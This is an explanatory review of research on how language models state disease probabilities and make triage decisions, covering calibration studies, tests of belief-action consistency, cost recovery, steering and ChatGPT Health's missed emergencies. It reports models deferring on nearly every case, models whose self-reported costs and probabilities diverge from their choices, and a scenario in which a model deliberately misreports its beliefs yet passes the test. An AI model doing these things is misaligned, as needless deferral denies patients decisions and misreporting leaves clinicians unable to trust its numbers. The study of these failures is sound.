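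Language models can also rank patients by risk poorly. *TRIAGE* (2026) tested models on vital signs and laboratory values recorded at irregular intervals. Without training for the task, GPT-5.1 scored 7.0 points below GRU-D, a neural network designed for such data, on one dataset and 47.3 points below it on another. These scores are on a hundred-point measure of ranking that is sensitive to false alarms when the outcome is rare. An open model from OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b, had an average calibration error of 0.239. The system that *TRIAGE* proposes, a language model with further training on these tasks, had the lowest calibration error on every dataset. The poor results therefore came from models that had not been adapted to the task, which is how most people use them.

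### GPT-5.5 and two intensive-care specialists

The most informative recent comparison with doctors concerns bleeding around the brain from a burst artery. In the two weeks after such a bleed, part of the brain may lose its blood supply, a complication called delayed cerebral ischaemia. Ay, Tüfek Öztan and colleagues (2026), in *Phase-Based Dynamic Prediction of Delayed Cerebral Ischemia After Aneurysmal Subarachnoid Hemorrhage*, reviewed the records of 216 consecutive patients at a Turkish hospital. A panel that had not seen any predictions decided which patients had developed the complication. It could not decide in 15 cases, and 60 of the other 201 patients had developed it.

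GPT-5.5 Thinking and two specialists assessed each patient three times, using data from day 1, then days 1 and 3, then days 1, 3 and 5. In May 2026 the researchers gave the data to the model through the ordinary ChatGPT website, opening a new conversation each time, and asked for a percentage, a confidence level and a category of low, moderate or high risk. The specialists, who had 14 and 16 years of experience in intensive care, chose one of four probability ranges and a risk category.

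The model discriminated about as well as the specialists, with AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.75 against 0.71 to 0.76. The difference was within the 0.10 margin that Ay and colleagues had set in advance for calling the model no worse. The comparison slightly favoured the model, because it gave exact percentages, which separate patients more finely than the four ranges the specialists used. When Ay and colleagues sorted the model's percentages into the same ranges, its AUROC on day 1 fell to 0.67, and they could no longer show that it was within the margin. The model also did not consistently beat three severity scores that doctors calculate at admission, the best of which reached 0.72.

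The model's calibration was much better than in the mortality study. Its *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if it happened, 0 if not), was between 0.183 and 0.189. Giving every patient the average risk of 29.9% would have scored 0.210, so the model's percentages reduced that error by roughly a tenth. By day 5 it somewhat overestimated the risk, which was about 32% when it stated 40%. The model also had less room to overestimate a complication that affects nearly a third of patients than a death rate of 2.6%.

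The model generally called patients low-risk less often than the two specialists did. This seemed to make it safer for patients who went on to develop the complication. It called 11.7% of them low-risk on day 1, 5.0% on day 3 and 3.3% on day 5, while one specialist's rates ranged from 11.7% to 15.0% and the other's from 16.7% to 23.3%. But it also raised concern more often about patients who never developed the complication, calling them low-risk in 30.5% of assessments, compared with about 53% for the specialists.

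Ay and colleagues conclude that the advantage came from a more cautious threshold. The model and the specialists had similar trade-off curves, but the model's threshold caught more true cases and raised more false alarms. Either specialist could have made the same trade by calling fewer patients low-risk. Whether that would be an improvement depends on how the burden of extra scans and monitoring compares with the harm of a missed case, which the AUROC doesn't measure.

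The model's confidence level was of little use for telling right predictions from wrong ones. It averaged about 74% when the model was right and 73% when it was wrong, and about a quarter of the predictions with a confidence of 75% or more were wrong. Yet the probabilities were highly repeatable. When the researchers ran the model three times on 20 patients, the percentages differed by an average of 3.9 points. A doctor who repeated a question and got the same answer would therefore have learned little about whether it was right.

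The study covers only one hospital and excludes patients who died before day 5, who were the most severely ill. But it uses real patients and a recent model, which is uncommon in this literature.

### Updating after a test

A model can start from the wrong probability of disease and still revise it correctly after a test result, or the reverse. Working in odds makes it possible to check the two separately. *Bayesian Diagnosis of Occlusion Myocardial Infarction* explains that the odds after a test equal the odds before it multiplied by the result's *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more common the result is in people with the disease than in people without it.

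For the man with the tight chest, a positive test had a likelihood ratio of 90%/20% = 4.5, which raised his probability from 8% to 28%. If a model stated 8% before the test and 60% after it, it would have raised the odds by a factor of about 17, nearly four times as much as the result justified. The update would be wrong even if the 8% was right.

Early systems had trouble with the calculation itself. *ChatGPT and post-test probability* (2023) found that ChatGPT made mistakes on problems that combined a test result with a symptom when the wording included medical terms, and suggested passing the arithmetic to a separate program. That would fix the arithmetic, but the program would still need a starting probability and the test's error rates, which require medical knowledge.

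Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, compared language models' probability estimates with those of clinicians. They used five primary-care cases that had reference values from research. In earlier work, 553 practitioners, mostly doctors, had estimated the probability of disease in these cases before and after a test. OpenAI's o1-preview did about as well as the older GPT-4, and came closer to the reference values than GPT-4 and the practitioners only for the exercise stress test for coronary artery disease. Its improvement over GPT-4 was much larger on a separate set of five cases about how to manage a patient, where its median score was 86%, against 42% for GPT-4.

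According to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians, *Science* published the study on 30 April 2026 under a title without the word "superhuman". The model is older than that date suggests, since OpenAI released it in September 2024. Five cases are also too few to show how well any model updates its probabilities in general.

A more recent hint comes from the patients with brain bleeds. Among the 185 with no sign of the complication by day 5, the model's AUROC was 0.706 on day 1 and 0.710 on day 5, so either the additional data contained little that was predictive or the model failed to use it. In the full group, the AUROC rose from 0.703 with one day of data to 0.747 with three. However, 16 of the 60 patients who developed the complication already showed signs of it by day 5, so some of the later data described an event that had begun. The specialists' scores rose in a similar way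 in the full group, so the difficulty may lie in the disease rather than the model.

Most patients never see a percentage, only words like "unlikely" or "possible". *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models attach higher probabilities to such expressions than people do, and that asking the models to explain their answers did not reliably correct this. If a model uses the words in the same sense when it writes, a patient who reads "unlikely" will think the risk is lower than the model's own figure, which is dangerous if the patient may be having a heart attack. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) reports that models are generally consistent when they put risks into words, but that the words don't match the numbers well.

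### Testing whether a model acts on its stated probability

None of these studies shows whether the probability a model states is related to its decisions. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, by Yamin and colleagues, addresses that question by asking for the probability and the decision in separate conversations, so the model can't adjust either answer to match the other. The paper first appeared as *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* in February 2026.

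The roughly rational decision-maker with whom Yamin and colleagues compare the model is the *perturbed utility maximiser*. This agent does not have to pick the best action every time. It sets the chance q_a of taking each action a so as to maximise

Σ q_a × EU_a − C(q),

where EU_a is the expected utility of action a and C(q) is a penalty that depends only on the chances themselves. The penalty has to be *strictly convex*, so that a mixture of two different sets of chances always has a lower penalty than the average of the two. In one common version, the penalty grows as the agent concentrates its choices on a single action. An agent of this type almost always picks the better action when the difference is large and chooses nearly at random when it is small. For the man with a 10% chance of a heart attack, the expected losses were 0.9 for hospital and 1.0 for home, and the agent would send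 him in about 52% of the time. At 50%, with losses of 0.5 and 5, it would send him in about 99% of the time.

Different penalties can represent different kinds of agent. One version penalises departures from a habitual way of responding, much as developers do when they fine-tune a language model. Another represents an agent that guards against the worst case because it is unsure of its own utilities. The test is lenient because it allows for all these kinds of agent.

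Under the independence condition, if the probability a model states is its belief, its action should add no information about whether the patient is ill. A model might give patients A and B each a 30% chance of having a disease but, in a separate conversation, diagnose the disease in A and rule it out in B. One such pair proves nothing, because the model chooses partly at random. But that randomness is unrelated to who is ill, so over many pairs, patients like A should be ill no more often than patients like B.

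Suppose the model gives each of 100 patients a 30% probability of having a disease, then diagnoses it in 40 of them and rules it out in 60. If 18 of the 40 and 12 of the 60 have the disease, the rates are 45% and 20%, so the model fails the condition. Its stated probability is still calibrated, since 30 of the 100 patients have the disease. Recalibration would not help, because it would replace 30% with the same new figure for all 100 patients.

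An agent that named a random number and then acted at random would satisfy the independence condition, so there has to be another requirement.

Under the **monotonicity condition**, the model's choices should also follow its stated probability as it rises. With only two actions, the model should diagnose the disease more often as the probability increases. Adding deferral as a third action complicates this, because a sensible agent defers more often near the middle of the probability range than at either end. Yamin and colleagues therefore weight each action by how much more it is worth if the patient is ill than if the patient is well. The average weight of the chosen actions should rise with the stated probability.

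Nobody knows a model's weights, so the test looks for any that work. Imagine that the model's choices were as follows:

| Stated probability | Rule out | Defer | Diagnose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 20% | 0% |
| Middle | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| High | 10% | 40% | 50% |

With weights of 0 for ruling out, 0.75 for deferring and 1 for diagnosing, the average goes from 0.15 to 0.475 to 0.80. Each step is 0.325, and this is the test's result because no other weights between 0 and 1 make the smaller of the two steps larger. A positive result means the choices move steadily with the probability, and zero means they sometimes don't change when it does. If the result is negative, no utilities could make the choices fit the stated probabilities.

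### Why the two conditions are enough

Every perturbed utility maximiser that reports its belief meets both conditions. Independence holds because the patient's description can affect the agent's choices only through its belief. Monotonicity follows from comparing the agent's mix of choices when its belief is 20% with its mix when its belief is 40%. At 20%, the first mix must score at least as well as the second, including the penalty. At 40%, the second must score at least as well as the first. When these two inequalities are added, the penalties cancel, and the result is that the mix at 40% must favour the actions that are worth more when the patient is ill at least as much as the mix at 20% does.

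The converse is also true. If a model's answers meet both conditions, one can construct an agent whose beliefs are the stated probabilities and who behaves exactly as the model did. Monotonicity guarantees that some utilities and a penalty (which may have to be convex but not strictly convex) make the observed mix of choices optimal at each stated probability. The agent draws its actions from that mix. Independence guarantees that its actions are related to the patients' illnesses in the same way as the model's were. No further analysis of the stated probabilities, actions and outcomes from that task could distinguish the agent from the model.

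So the conditions are jointly necessary and sufficient, and the researcher doesn't need to know the model's values to apply the test. But the test also can't rule out any particular values, so a model that treated false alarms as a thousand times worse than missed cases could pass.

### What the models did

Yamin and colleagues ran the test on four diagnostic tasks. One used heart recordings and scans from Columbia University Medical Center, and another used a US telephone survey that included questions about diabetes. The other two used belief networks that a paediatrics expert had built for children with fever and for crying babies. The models received each case as a short description, such as a man aged 50 to 69 with a particular abnormality on his heart recording. They could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

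The four models were GPT-5 with high reasoning, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama-4 Scout. Each ran on 200 cases per task, five times per case.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the independence condition. To measure the size of the failure, the researchers trained one statistical predictor to estimate the patient's condition from the stated probability alone and another to estimate it from both the probability and the model's action. The table gives the average reduction in squared error from adding the action, and the number of tasks on which the choices were strictly monotonic.

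| Model | Reduction in prediction error (95% interval) | Tasks with strict monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% (1.3 to 8.5) | 2 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% (−1.2 to 13.5) | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% (−4.8 to 15.1) | 3 of 4 |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% (6.1 to 24.3) | 2 of 4 |

The actions of GPT-5 with high reasoning revealed little that its stated probability left out, while Llama-4 Scout's revealed about three times as much. The average reduction also varied by task, from 16% for heart disease to 2% for fever. In a few combinations, the action did not improve the predictions, even though the more sensitive statistical test had detected a dependence.

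Part of the gap between what the models seemed to know and what they stated may be noise. When Yamin and colleagues repeated the same question, the stated probability typically varied by about ten percentage points. If each answer is a noisy reading of the same evidence, then an action from a separate conversation is a second reading, and two noisy readings predict better than one. The independence condition would therefore fail even if a model's stated probabilities differed from its beliefs only by noise. Averaging many stated probabilities for each patient before running the test would show how much of the gap is noise.

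Miscalibration does not explain the failures. The researchers recalibrated the stated probabilities against the true outcomes and repeated the test. All 16 combinations failed again, and the measured dependence increased in 15 of them. The recalibration method can give different stated probabilities the same corrected value, which discards some of the information that separated the patients.

The monotonicity results were better. Nine of the 16 combinations were strictly monotonic, and six more were compatible with choices that never moved in the wrong direction, though not with a steady shift. Only Llama-4 Scout on the fever task violated the condition, by a small margin. On the crying task, the same model had the strongest monotonic pattern of all, but its actions also revealed the most beyond its stated probabilities. A model's choices can therefore follow its stated probabilities closely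 even when those probabilities leave out some of what influences the choices.

Yamin and colleagues also checked whether a model's stated probability depended on how they asked for it. In some conversations they told the model that they would score its answer by squared error, under which the best strategy is to report one's true belief. The answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they did when the researchers repeated the question. Llama-4 Scout's changed by about 22 percentage points, more than twice its usual variation, so it is hard to say which answer would count as its belief.

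### Probabilities that don't average out

A model's stated probabilities can also contradict each other. Suppose a model gives the man a 10% chance of a heart attack and a 30% chance that his pain spreads to his arm. Asked separately, it puts his chance of a heart attack at 20% if the pain spreads and 8% if it does not. These answers imply an overall chance of 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 8% = 11.6%, not 10%.

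Yamin and colleagues ran this check by withholding one of a patient's characteristics and asking the models for all the probabilities involved. The models' contradictions were typically much larger than those of a statistical predictor trained on the true probabilities, and no model was best throughout. Models that did well on the tests of belief and action did not necessarily do well on this check, because an agent can act consistently on beliefs that contradict each other.

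These contradictions matter most when a model decides whether to gather more evidence. If the probabilities after each possible test result don't average back to the starting probability, the calculated value of the test is unreliable. The model could then order a useless scan or skip a useful question, even while acting sensibly on every probability it stated.

### How far the results reach

The results on beliefs and actions come from short descriptions that list a few characteristics, and from models that are no longer the newest. Ay and colleagues were already using GPT-5.5 in May 2026. The gap was smaller for the stronger models than for Llama-4 Scout, which is some reason to expect newer models to do at least as well, but each new model and task needs to be tested separately.

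Passing does not prove that a model holds the belief it reports. Yamin and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport deliberately and still pass. Suppose a model always stated half of the probability it acted on. Halving would preserve the order of its numbers and all the information in them, so the model would meet both conditions. If it treated a missed case as ten times as bad as a false alarm, it would start sending patients to hospital when its real belief reached 9.1%, which it would report as about 4.5%. An observer who trusted the reported numbers would conclude that it treated a missed case as 21 times as bad.

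## How does a model weigh a missed disease against a false alarm?

A model can act consistently on its stated probabilities and still have bad priorities, such as treating an unnecessary night in hospital as worse than a missed heart attack. In May 2026, Yamin and colleagues published a method for inferring a model's priorities. It borrows the idea of *revealed preference* from economics, where researchers infer what people want from what they choose. The researchers look at the decisions a model makes at different stated probabilities and infer how much weight the model gives each error.

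### Recovering the costs from the choices

The researchers ask for the probability of a disease and for the decision in separate conversations, as in their test of beliefs and actions. To get the decision, they ask whether the model can make one and what it would decide if it had to. They count a "no" to the first question as deferral.

They then assume that the choices follow a *softmax*, a formula that turns expected costs into chances of being chosen:

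chance of action a = exp(−EC_a/β) / Σ_b exp(−EC_b/β).

EC_a is the expected cost of action a, calculated from the stated probability, and the sum is over all available actions b. The number β sets how random the choices are. With β at 1, this is the same rule that led an agent to send the man with a 10% chance of a heart attack to hospital about 52% of the time. The randomness stands for whatever affects a choice besides the probability and the costs.

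The last step is *maximum likelihood*, a search for the costs that would make the observed choices most probable. Suppose a model can only diagnose a disease or rule it out, and the researchers ask it about each of three patients 100 times. The table compares its choices with the predictions from three pairs of costs, with β set to 1. Each pair gives the cost of a false alarm first, then the cost of a missed case.

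| Stated probability | Times diagnosed | Predicted, costs 2 and 2 | Predicted, costs 2 and 10 | Predicted, costs 2 and 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31 of 100 | 17% | 31% | 90% |
| 20% | 60 of 100 | 23% | 60% | 99.8% |
| 30% | 83 of 100 | 31% | 83% | over 99.9% |

Penalties of 2 for a false alarm and 10 for a missed disease fit the model's decisions best, so the estimated ratio is 5:1. At that ratio, the threshold for diagnosis is a 16.7% probability of disease, which lies between the probability for the patient the model usually ruled out and the probabilities for the two it usually diagnosed.

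We can recover only the ratios between costs from an agent's choices. The formula divides every cost by β, which sets how random the choices are, so costs of 4 and 20 with β at 2 give the same predictions as costs of 2 and 10 with β at 1. We therefore can't tell whether an agent has large costs and a lot of randomness or small costs and little randomness. Yamin and colleagues fix β at 1 and report the cost of a missed case and the cost of deferral, each divided by the cost of a false alarm.

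The method needs the stated probabilities because the same choices can fit very different costs. If the model in the table had made the same choices but stated probabilities of 5%, 10% and 15%, the best-fitting costs would be 2 and 22, a ratio of 11:1.

Nobody can observe a model's actual beliefs, so Yamin and colleagues tested how much errors in the stated probabilities would change the recovered ratios. When they added random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average, the ratios typically changed by 1% to 2.5%. Replacing each stated probability with the average of five answers changed them by less than 2%. These checks suggest that random errors have little effect, since they partly cancel out. The checks don't cover a constant bias, though, and halving every probability in the example more than doubled the ratio. A recovered ratio therefore describes a model's choices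 only relative to the probabilities it states.

### Deferring by default

Yamin and colleagues applied the method to the four diagnostic tasks and four models from their study of beliefs and actions. In several combinations of model and task, the model deferred almost every time, so the fitted penalty for deferral was close to zero. They interpret this as a default under which a wrong diagnosis is so bad that handing the case over is nearly always better.

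Suppose the loss is 0.05 for deferral, 2 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm. Deferral is then the best choice for any probability of disease between 2.5% and 95%. Near-constant deferral also makes the ratio of the missed-case loss to the false-alarm loss hard to estimate, because only the few patients in whom the model diagnoses or rules out disease provide much information about it. The second question in the prompt is what the model would decide if it had to. A fit to those answers alone could show how the model weighs the two errors when it can't defer.

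The models became more decisive when the prompt included a probability. Yamin and colleagues tested two versions, one with the probability the model had stated in a separate conversation and one with a reference probability calculated from the data. Both versions raised the implied penalty for deferring. The result for the model's own probability is odd, because an agent that already held that belief would learn nothing from seeing it and should choose as before.

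The wording of the prompts may explain part of the change. Asking whether a model *can* make a decision sounds like a question about its ability. A model might answer "no" without weighing one error against the other, because its training discourages diagnosing anyone from a two-line description. Each prompt also ends with a sample answer to show the format. The sample answer to the question about deciding is "No" in the plain prompt and "Yes" in the prompts that supply a probability, so models may have copied the sample to some extent. Running all the prompts with the same sample answer would show how much of the change came from the probability.

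### Asking the model for its costs

Asking a model how it weighs the two errors would be much easier than inferring this from hundreds of choices. Yamin and colleagues asked both about each task in general and about individual patients. They then used the model's stated probability and stated weights to calculate the best action for each patient, and counted how often the model had taken that action. They did the same with the weights inferred from its choices.

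| Model | Agreement with costs reported in general | Agreement with costs reported per patient | Agreement with recovered costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 57.9% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 28.0% | 82.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 32.4% | 73.1% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 54.8% | 60.4% | 61.3% |

All the models reported weighing missed cases more heavily, relative to false alarms, than their choices implied. Both versions of GPT-5 also overstated the penalty they placed on deferral. Yamin and colleagues conclude that models often can't accurately describe the trade-off behind their decisions.

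The researchers told the model that it was helping to design a diagnostic system, or to decide about a patient, and asked what the costs "should be", which does not quite test whether it can describe its own behaviour. A doctor might sincerely reply that a missed case should count twenty times as much as a false alarm and still practise as if it counted five times as much. *Alignment Revisited* (Gu, Wang and Han, 2025) draws a similar distinction between a model's support for general principles and the preferences inferred from its decisions in particular situations. The mismatch shows that a hospital can't rely on a model's recommended costs to predict its decisions. Whether the model could describe those decisions if asked directly remains open.

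High agreement with the recovered costs can also mean very little. If a model defers for 95% of patients, the rule "always defer" matches 95% of its decisions without using any information about the patients. The fitting procedure can produce this rule by setting the cost of deferral close to zero. A model that deferred 95% of the time at random would get the same score.

The most extreme result came from GPT-5 with minimal reasoning on the diabetes task. Its decisions agreed with its recovered costs 98.6% of the time and with its self-reported costs 0% of the time, most likely because it gave the same answer, probably "defer", for almost every patient.

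One badly chosen number is enough to produce a score near zero. Suppose a model defers for 98 patients out of 100 but reports costs of 2 for a false alarm, 10 for a missed case and 2 for deferral. Given the first two costs, deferral can be the best choice only if its cost is below 2 × 10/(2 + 10), or about 1.67. At a cost of 2, deferral is never the best choice, so the reported costs could match at most two of the 100 decisions. If the model had reported 0.1 for deferral and left the other costs alone, deferral would be best when the probability of disease is between 1% and 95%, and agreement could be close to perfect.

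The diabetes task accounts for about half of the overall gap between the general self-reports and the recovered costs. Average agreement on that task was 29.0% for the self-reports and 86.8% for the recovered costs. The figures were much closer on the heart disease task, at 58.9% and 73.0%.

For Llama-4 Scout, the recovered costs matched the model's decisions hardly better than the costs it reported for individual patients, and on three of the four tasks they did worse. This can happen because maximum likelihood selects costs that make the whole pattern of choices probable, and those may not match the largest number of choices. The comparison generally favours the recovered costs, since the researchers fitted them to the same decisions they were meant to match. With so few numbers to fit, that advantage is probably small where a model's choices vary, but it is large where the model nearly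 always makes the same choice.

Agreement with the recovered costs rose to between 85% and 100% when the prompt included the model's own stated probability. GPT-5 with high reasoning reached 100% on every task, so fixed cut-offs on its stated probability reproduce all of its decisions. With the plain prompt, it had reached only 60.8% on the crying task, so it apparently decided more consistently when given its probability than when it had to judge the patient from the description.

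Other research suggests that stated and revealed preferences are hard to compare when a model can abstain. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) found that the correlation between the two depends heavily on how researchers elicit them. When models could abstain from the choices meant to reveal their preferences, they often did, and the correlation fell to near zero or below. Putting a model's stated preferences into its instructions before it made choices about risky AI behaviour did not reliably make its choices match them.

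### Telling the model which costs to use

If a model's default trade-off is unsuitable, a hospital can try *steering*, which means stating the desired trade-off in the prompt. Yamin and colleagues told each model what penalty to assign to a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral, then estimated its penalties again from its new decisions.

Yamin and colleagues measured progress towards the requested ratio in doublings. If a model starts at 2:1 and the prompt asks for 8:1, reaching 4:1 is one doubling out of two, or half the distance. They counted a response as on target if it covered between 80% and 120% of the distance, which in this example means a ratio between about 6:1 and 10.6:1.

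Most responses moved in the right direction, but the size of the movement varied a lot:

- **GPT-5 with high reasoning** was on target more often than any other model, and it moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings.
- **GPT-5 with minimal reasoning** was the most likely to move the right way but stop short, and it moved the wrong way in 25.0% of settings.
- **Llama-4 Scout** was the most likely to overshoot.
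- **DeepSeek-R1** moved the wrong way most often.

Wrong-way movements were more common for the cost of a missed case than for the cost of deferral. This is worrying because a hospital that asks for fewer missed cases would, in some settings, make the model less willing to diagnose the disease. Asking for a more extreme ratio would not correct the error. The results for deferral may look better than they should, because the prompts that stated costs also changed the sample answer from "No" to "Yes".

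Studies also differ on how well a prompt can steer this trade-off. In the triage study, the ratios that Yamin and colleagues recovered rose and fell with those in the prompt. But Liu and colleagues tested four models with publicly downloadable weights and found that only 2 of 12 combinations of model and phrasing responded to the stated error penalties in the right directions and the right order.

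Stating how bad a mistake would be also changed some models' probabilities, although this has no bearing on whether a patient is ill. When Yamin and colleagues added this information to the question about probability, the answers typically moved by 11 to 14 percentage points for the two versions of GPT-5, 16 for DeepSeek-R1 and 22 for Llama-4 Scout, compared with about ten when they repeated the plain question. For every model except Llama-4 Scout, the probabilities given with this information also did worse on the independence condition. The researchers therefore used the probabilities from the plain question in their main analysis.

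### Predicting what steering will achieve

A description of a model's costs is more useful if it predicts how the model will respond to a change. Yamin and colleagues tested this by calculating how much each steering prompt should help. They simulated an agent that held the model's stated probabilities and always took the best action, first under the model's default costs and then under the requested ones. The predicted gain was the percentage fall in total cost from the first simulation to the second, with both totals calculated from the patients' true conditions and the requested costs. They compared this with the fall the real model achieved.

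The correlation between predicted and actual gains was 0.56, where 1 would be a perfect positive linear relationship and 0 would be none. The recovered costs therefore gave some indication of where steering would help most, but predicted gains accounted for only about 31% of the variation in actual gains.

When the researchers replaced the requested costs in the simulation with the costs the model had adopted, the correlation rose to 0.91. They infer that steering fell short of the prediction mainly because models adopted the wrong costs, and that the models' decisions still made sense as responses to some set of costs. This inference is reasonable, but the higher correlation couldn't have been calculated before steering the model, because the researchers estimated the adopted costs from the same decisions whose results they were predicting. A hospital deciding whether to use a steering prompt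 would have only the weaker prediction, based on the requested costs.

The same approach failed when the intervention was to give the model a more accurate probability of disease. If a model's costs are fixed, receiving the true probability should improve its decisions by an amount calculable from the error in its original estimate. But the correlation between predicted and actual gains was −0.26, so models predicted to gain more tended, weakly, to gain less. Allowing the costs to change as well raised the correlation to 0.75, but those costs were again fitted after the event.

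Supplying the probability changed the models' apparent priorities as well as their information. They acted as if deferring had become worse relative to missing a disease or raising a false alarm. A hospital could easily cause this by accident if it connected a well-calibrated risk calculator to a language model, expecting only the probabilities to improve. The model might then hand far fewer patients over to staff.

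### Is there a stable utility to recover?

These experiments estimate priorities for one task at a time. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) take a broader approach, which they call "utility engineering". Yamin and colleagues describe it as asking models directly about their preferences among outcomes of every kind, such as whether they prefer a 10% decline in global poverty or receiving a horse.

Such comparisons don't require a stated probability, because each outcome is assumed to happen, and this removes one source of error. But they elicit only ordinal preferences, which rank the outcomes. Nearly everyone would rank a missed heart attack as worse than a wasted night in hospital. To set a threshold for sending someone to hospital, we also need to know *how much* worse it is.

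Yamin and colleagues report that revealed preferences describe a model's actions much better than stated ones. The stated preferences they tested were the weights that models recommended giving to diagnostic errors, so the result doesn't show how well a utility built from thousands of general comparisons would predict a model's diagnoses.

*What do LLMs value?* applies pairwise comparison to a narrower medical subject, the control of blood sugar. Five commercial models compared summaries of glucose readings from invented patients with type 1 diabetes, and the researchers turned the answers into a ranking. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones with an index based on clinicians' judgements. But when the researchers varied the readings, models sometimes disagreed with the index about the relative importance of slightly low and slightly high blood sugar. An average correlation therefore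 won't show whether models that rank most patients as clinicians do also weigh particular risks the same way.

A deeper objection is that a model may have no fixed utility. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), economists in the US Federal Reserve system, studied how models divide money in simple games. Most models favoured equal splits, and their choices implied a stronger dislike of inequality than people show in similar experiments. But the choices shifted when Cook and colleagues hid the social context of the game.

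Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* that models' attitudes to risk depend on whether a prompt gives probabilities in words or numbers. Prospect theory, developed by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, describes how people choose between gambles. It uses three numbers to describe how attitudes to risk vary with the size of a gain or loss, how much more a loss counts than an equal gain (*loss aversion*), and how people distort probabilities. Loss aversion resembles a cost ratio because both describe how heavily an agent weighs a bad outcome.

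The researchers gave seven models 35 choices between pairs of lotteries and repeated each choice 256 times. When the probabilities were given as numbers, the theory fitted five models acceptably and two poorly. Estimates of loss aversion also differed greatly between models. GPT-5-Mini weighed a loss 4.0 times as heavily as a gain, compared with 1.5 times for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 2.63 times in an earlier study of people.

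Next, Wang and colleagues worked out what probability each model took phrases such as "likely" and "doubtful" to mean. They had the model choose between a numerical chance of winning a prize and a "likely" chance of winning the same prize, and varied the number until it chose each option equally often. They then replaced the numbers in the original lotteries with phrases of roughly equivalent meaning. If only the probabilities mattered, the three estimates should have stayed about the same. For most models the first estimate did, but the estimates of loss aversion and probability distortion changed considerably. Larger models' estimates changed less than those of smaller models, but they still changed.

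This could matter in medicine because clinical notes often use phrases like "possible pneumonia". But Wang and colleagues draw conclusions only about lotteries, not diagnosis. They also turned off reasoning in the open models and told the others not to calculate expected values, though a model advising on patients would be free to do so.

Shifts of this kind make it hard to claim that a model has one set of values across tasks. But a hospital that uses one prompt for one type of patient only needs to know the model's ratio under those conditions and how much it moves when the wording changes slightly. If the ratio varied between 4:1 and 6:1, the threshold would fall between about 14% and 20%, and only patients whose probability of disease was in that range would get different advice. If it varied between 1:1 and 20:1, the threshold could be anywhere from about 5% to 50%, and the average ratio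 would be of little use.

Yamin and colleagues similarly argue that the recovered costs are useful even though the models are not fully rational, because these costs predict some of the effects of steering. The correlation of 0.56 modestly supports this for prompts that change the costs. For prompts that add a probability, the default costs predicted the gains so poorly that a hospital would have to re-estimate the ratio from new decisions.

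## Why did ChatGPT Health miss emergencies?

Yamin and colleagues also used their method to examine a failure in ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched to the public on 7 January 2026. Between 9 and 11 January, researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested it on 960 medical cases. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) reported that the product failed to recommend the emergency department in 52% of its answers about clear emergencies. The cause isn't clear from that figure. The product may have failed to identify the danger, it may have identified the danger but required too high a probability before recommending emergency care, or the format of the test may have distorted its advice.

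### What the test found

Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote 30 scenarios from 21 areas of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added findings such as blood test results. They made 16 variants of each of these 60 vignettes by changing the patient's race (Black or white), the patient's gender (man or woman), whether there was an *anchoring cue* (such as a friend's assurance that it was nothing serious), and whether there was an obstacle to care (such as a lack of insurance). ChatGPT Health had to explain its reasoning, state its confidence and choose one of four levels of urgency: stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now.

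Three physicians independently used published guidelines and their own expertise to decide the right level for each vignette, and they agreed closely. They settled on a single level for half of the vignettes and accepted either of two neighbouring levels for the other half, which were "edge cases".

In the clear cases, the product agreed with the physicians most often in the middle of the scale. It chose their level in 93% of answers about patients who should see a doctor within weeks and 77% about those who needed one within 24 to 48 hours, compared with 48% for emergencies and 35% for patients who could stay at home. It missed 33 of the 64 emergencies, each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It told most patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, but sent none of them to the emergency department.

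Anchoring cues had a significant effect only in the edge cases, where they raised the share of answers with a changed recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%. Some cues were false alarms rather than false reassurance, and only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Nearly all the changed recommendations that followed a cue were still acceptable to the physicians. Decision theory would predict roughly this, because weak evidence, such as a friend's opinion, can change the choice between two almost equally good actions. Race, sex and obstacles to care had no significant effect, but the data were too sparse to rule out a sizeable difference between Black and white patients.

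The 64 answers about emergencies came from four vignettes, each with 16 variations, and the vignettes described only two patients. One was a 36-year-old man whose asthma attack had not responded to four uses of his inhaler. The other was a 23-year-old man with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. The asthma patient accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The product missed the emergency in 88% of the answers about him and 16% of the answers about the diabetic patient, so the overall miss rate depended heavily on which patients were included in the test.

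Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health recommended the emergency department in all 128 answers. With these included, it missed the emergency in 33 of 192 answers, or 17%. The 52% miss rate therefore suggests that the product has trouble with illnesses that are dangerous because of how they may develop over the next few hours, but it is a poor estimate of how often the product missed emergencies in general.

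### Did the format cause the misses?

OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect normal use. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that the product is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for single recommendations from single messages. Ramaswamy and colleagues had argued in their paper that the test was, if anything, too easy, because real users leave out symptoms and misapply good advice. Settling the matter would require a test that includes the conversation. Follow-up questions may not solve the problem, however. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a triage benchmark covering 11 models, reports 67% accuracy when the models had enough information and 34% when they didn't.

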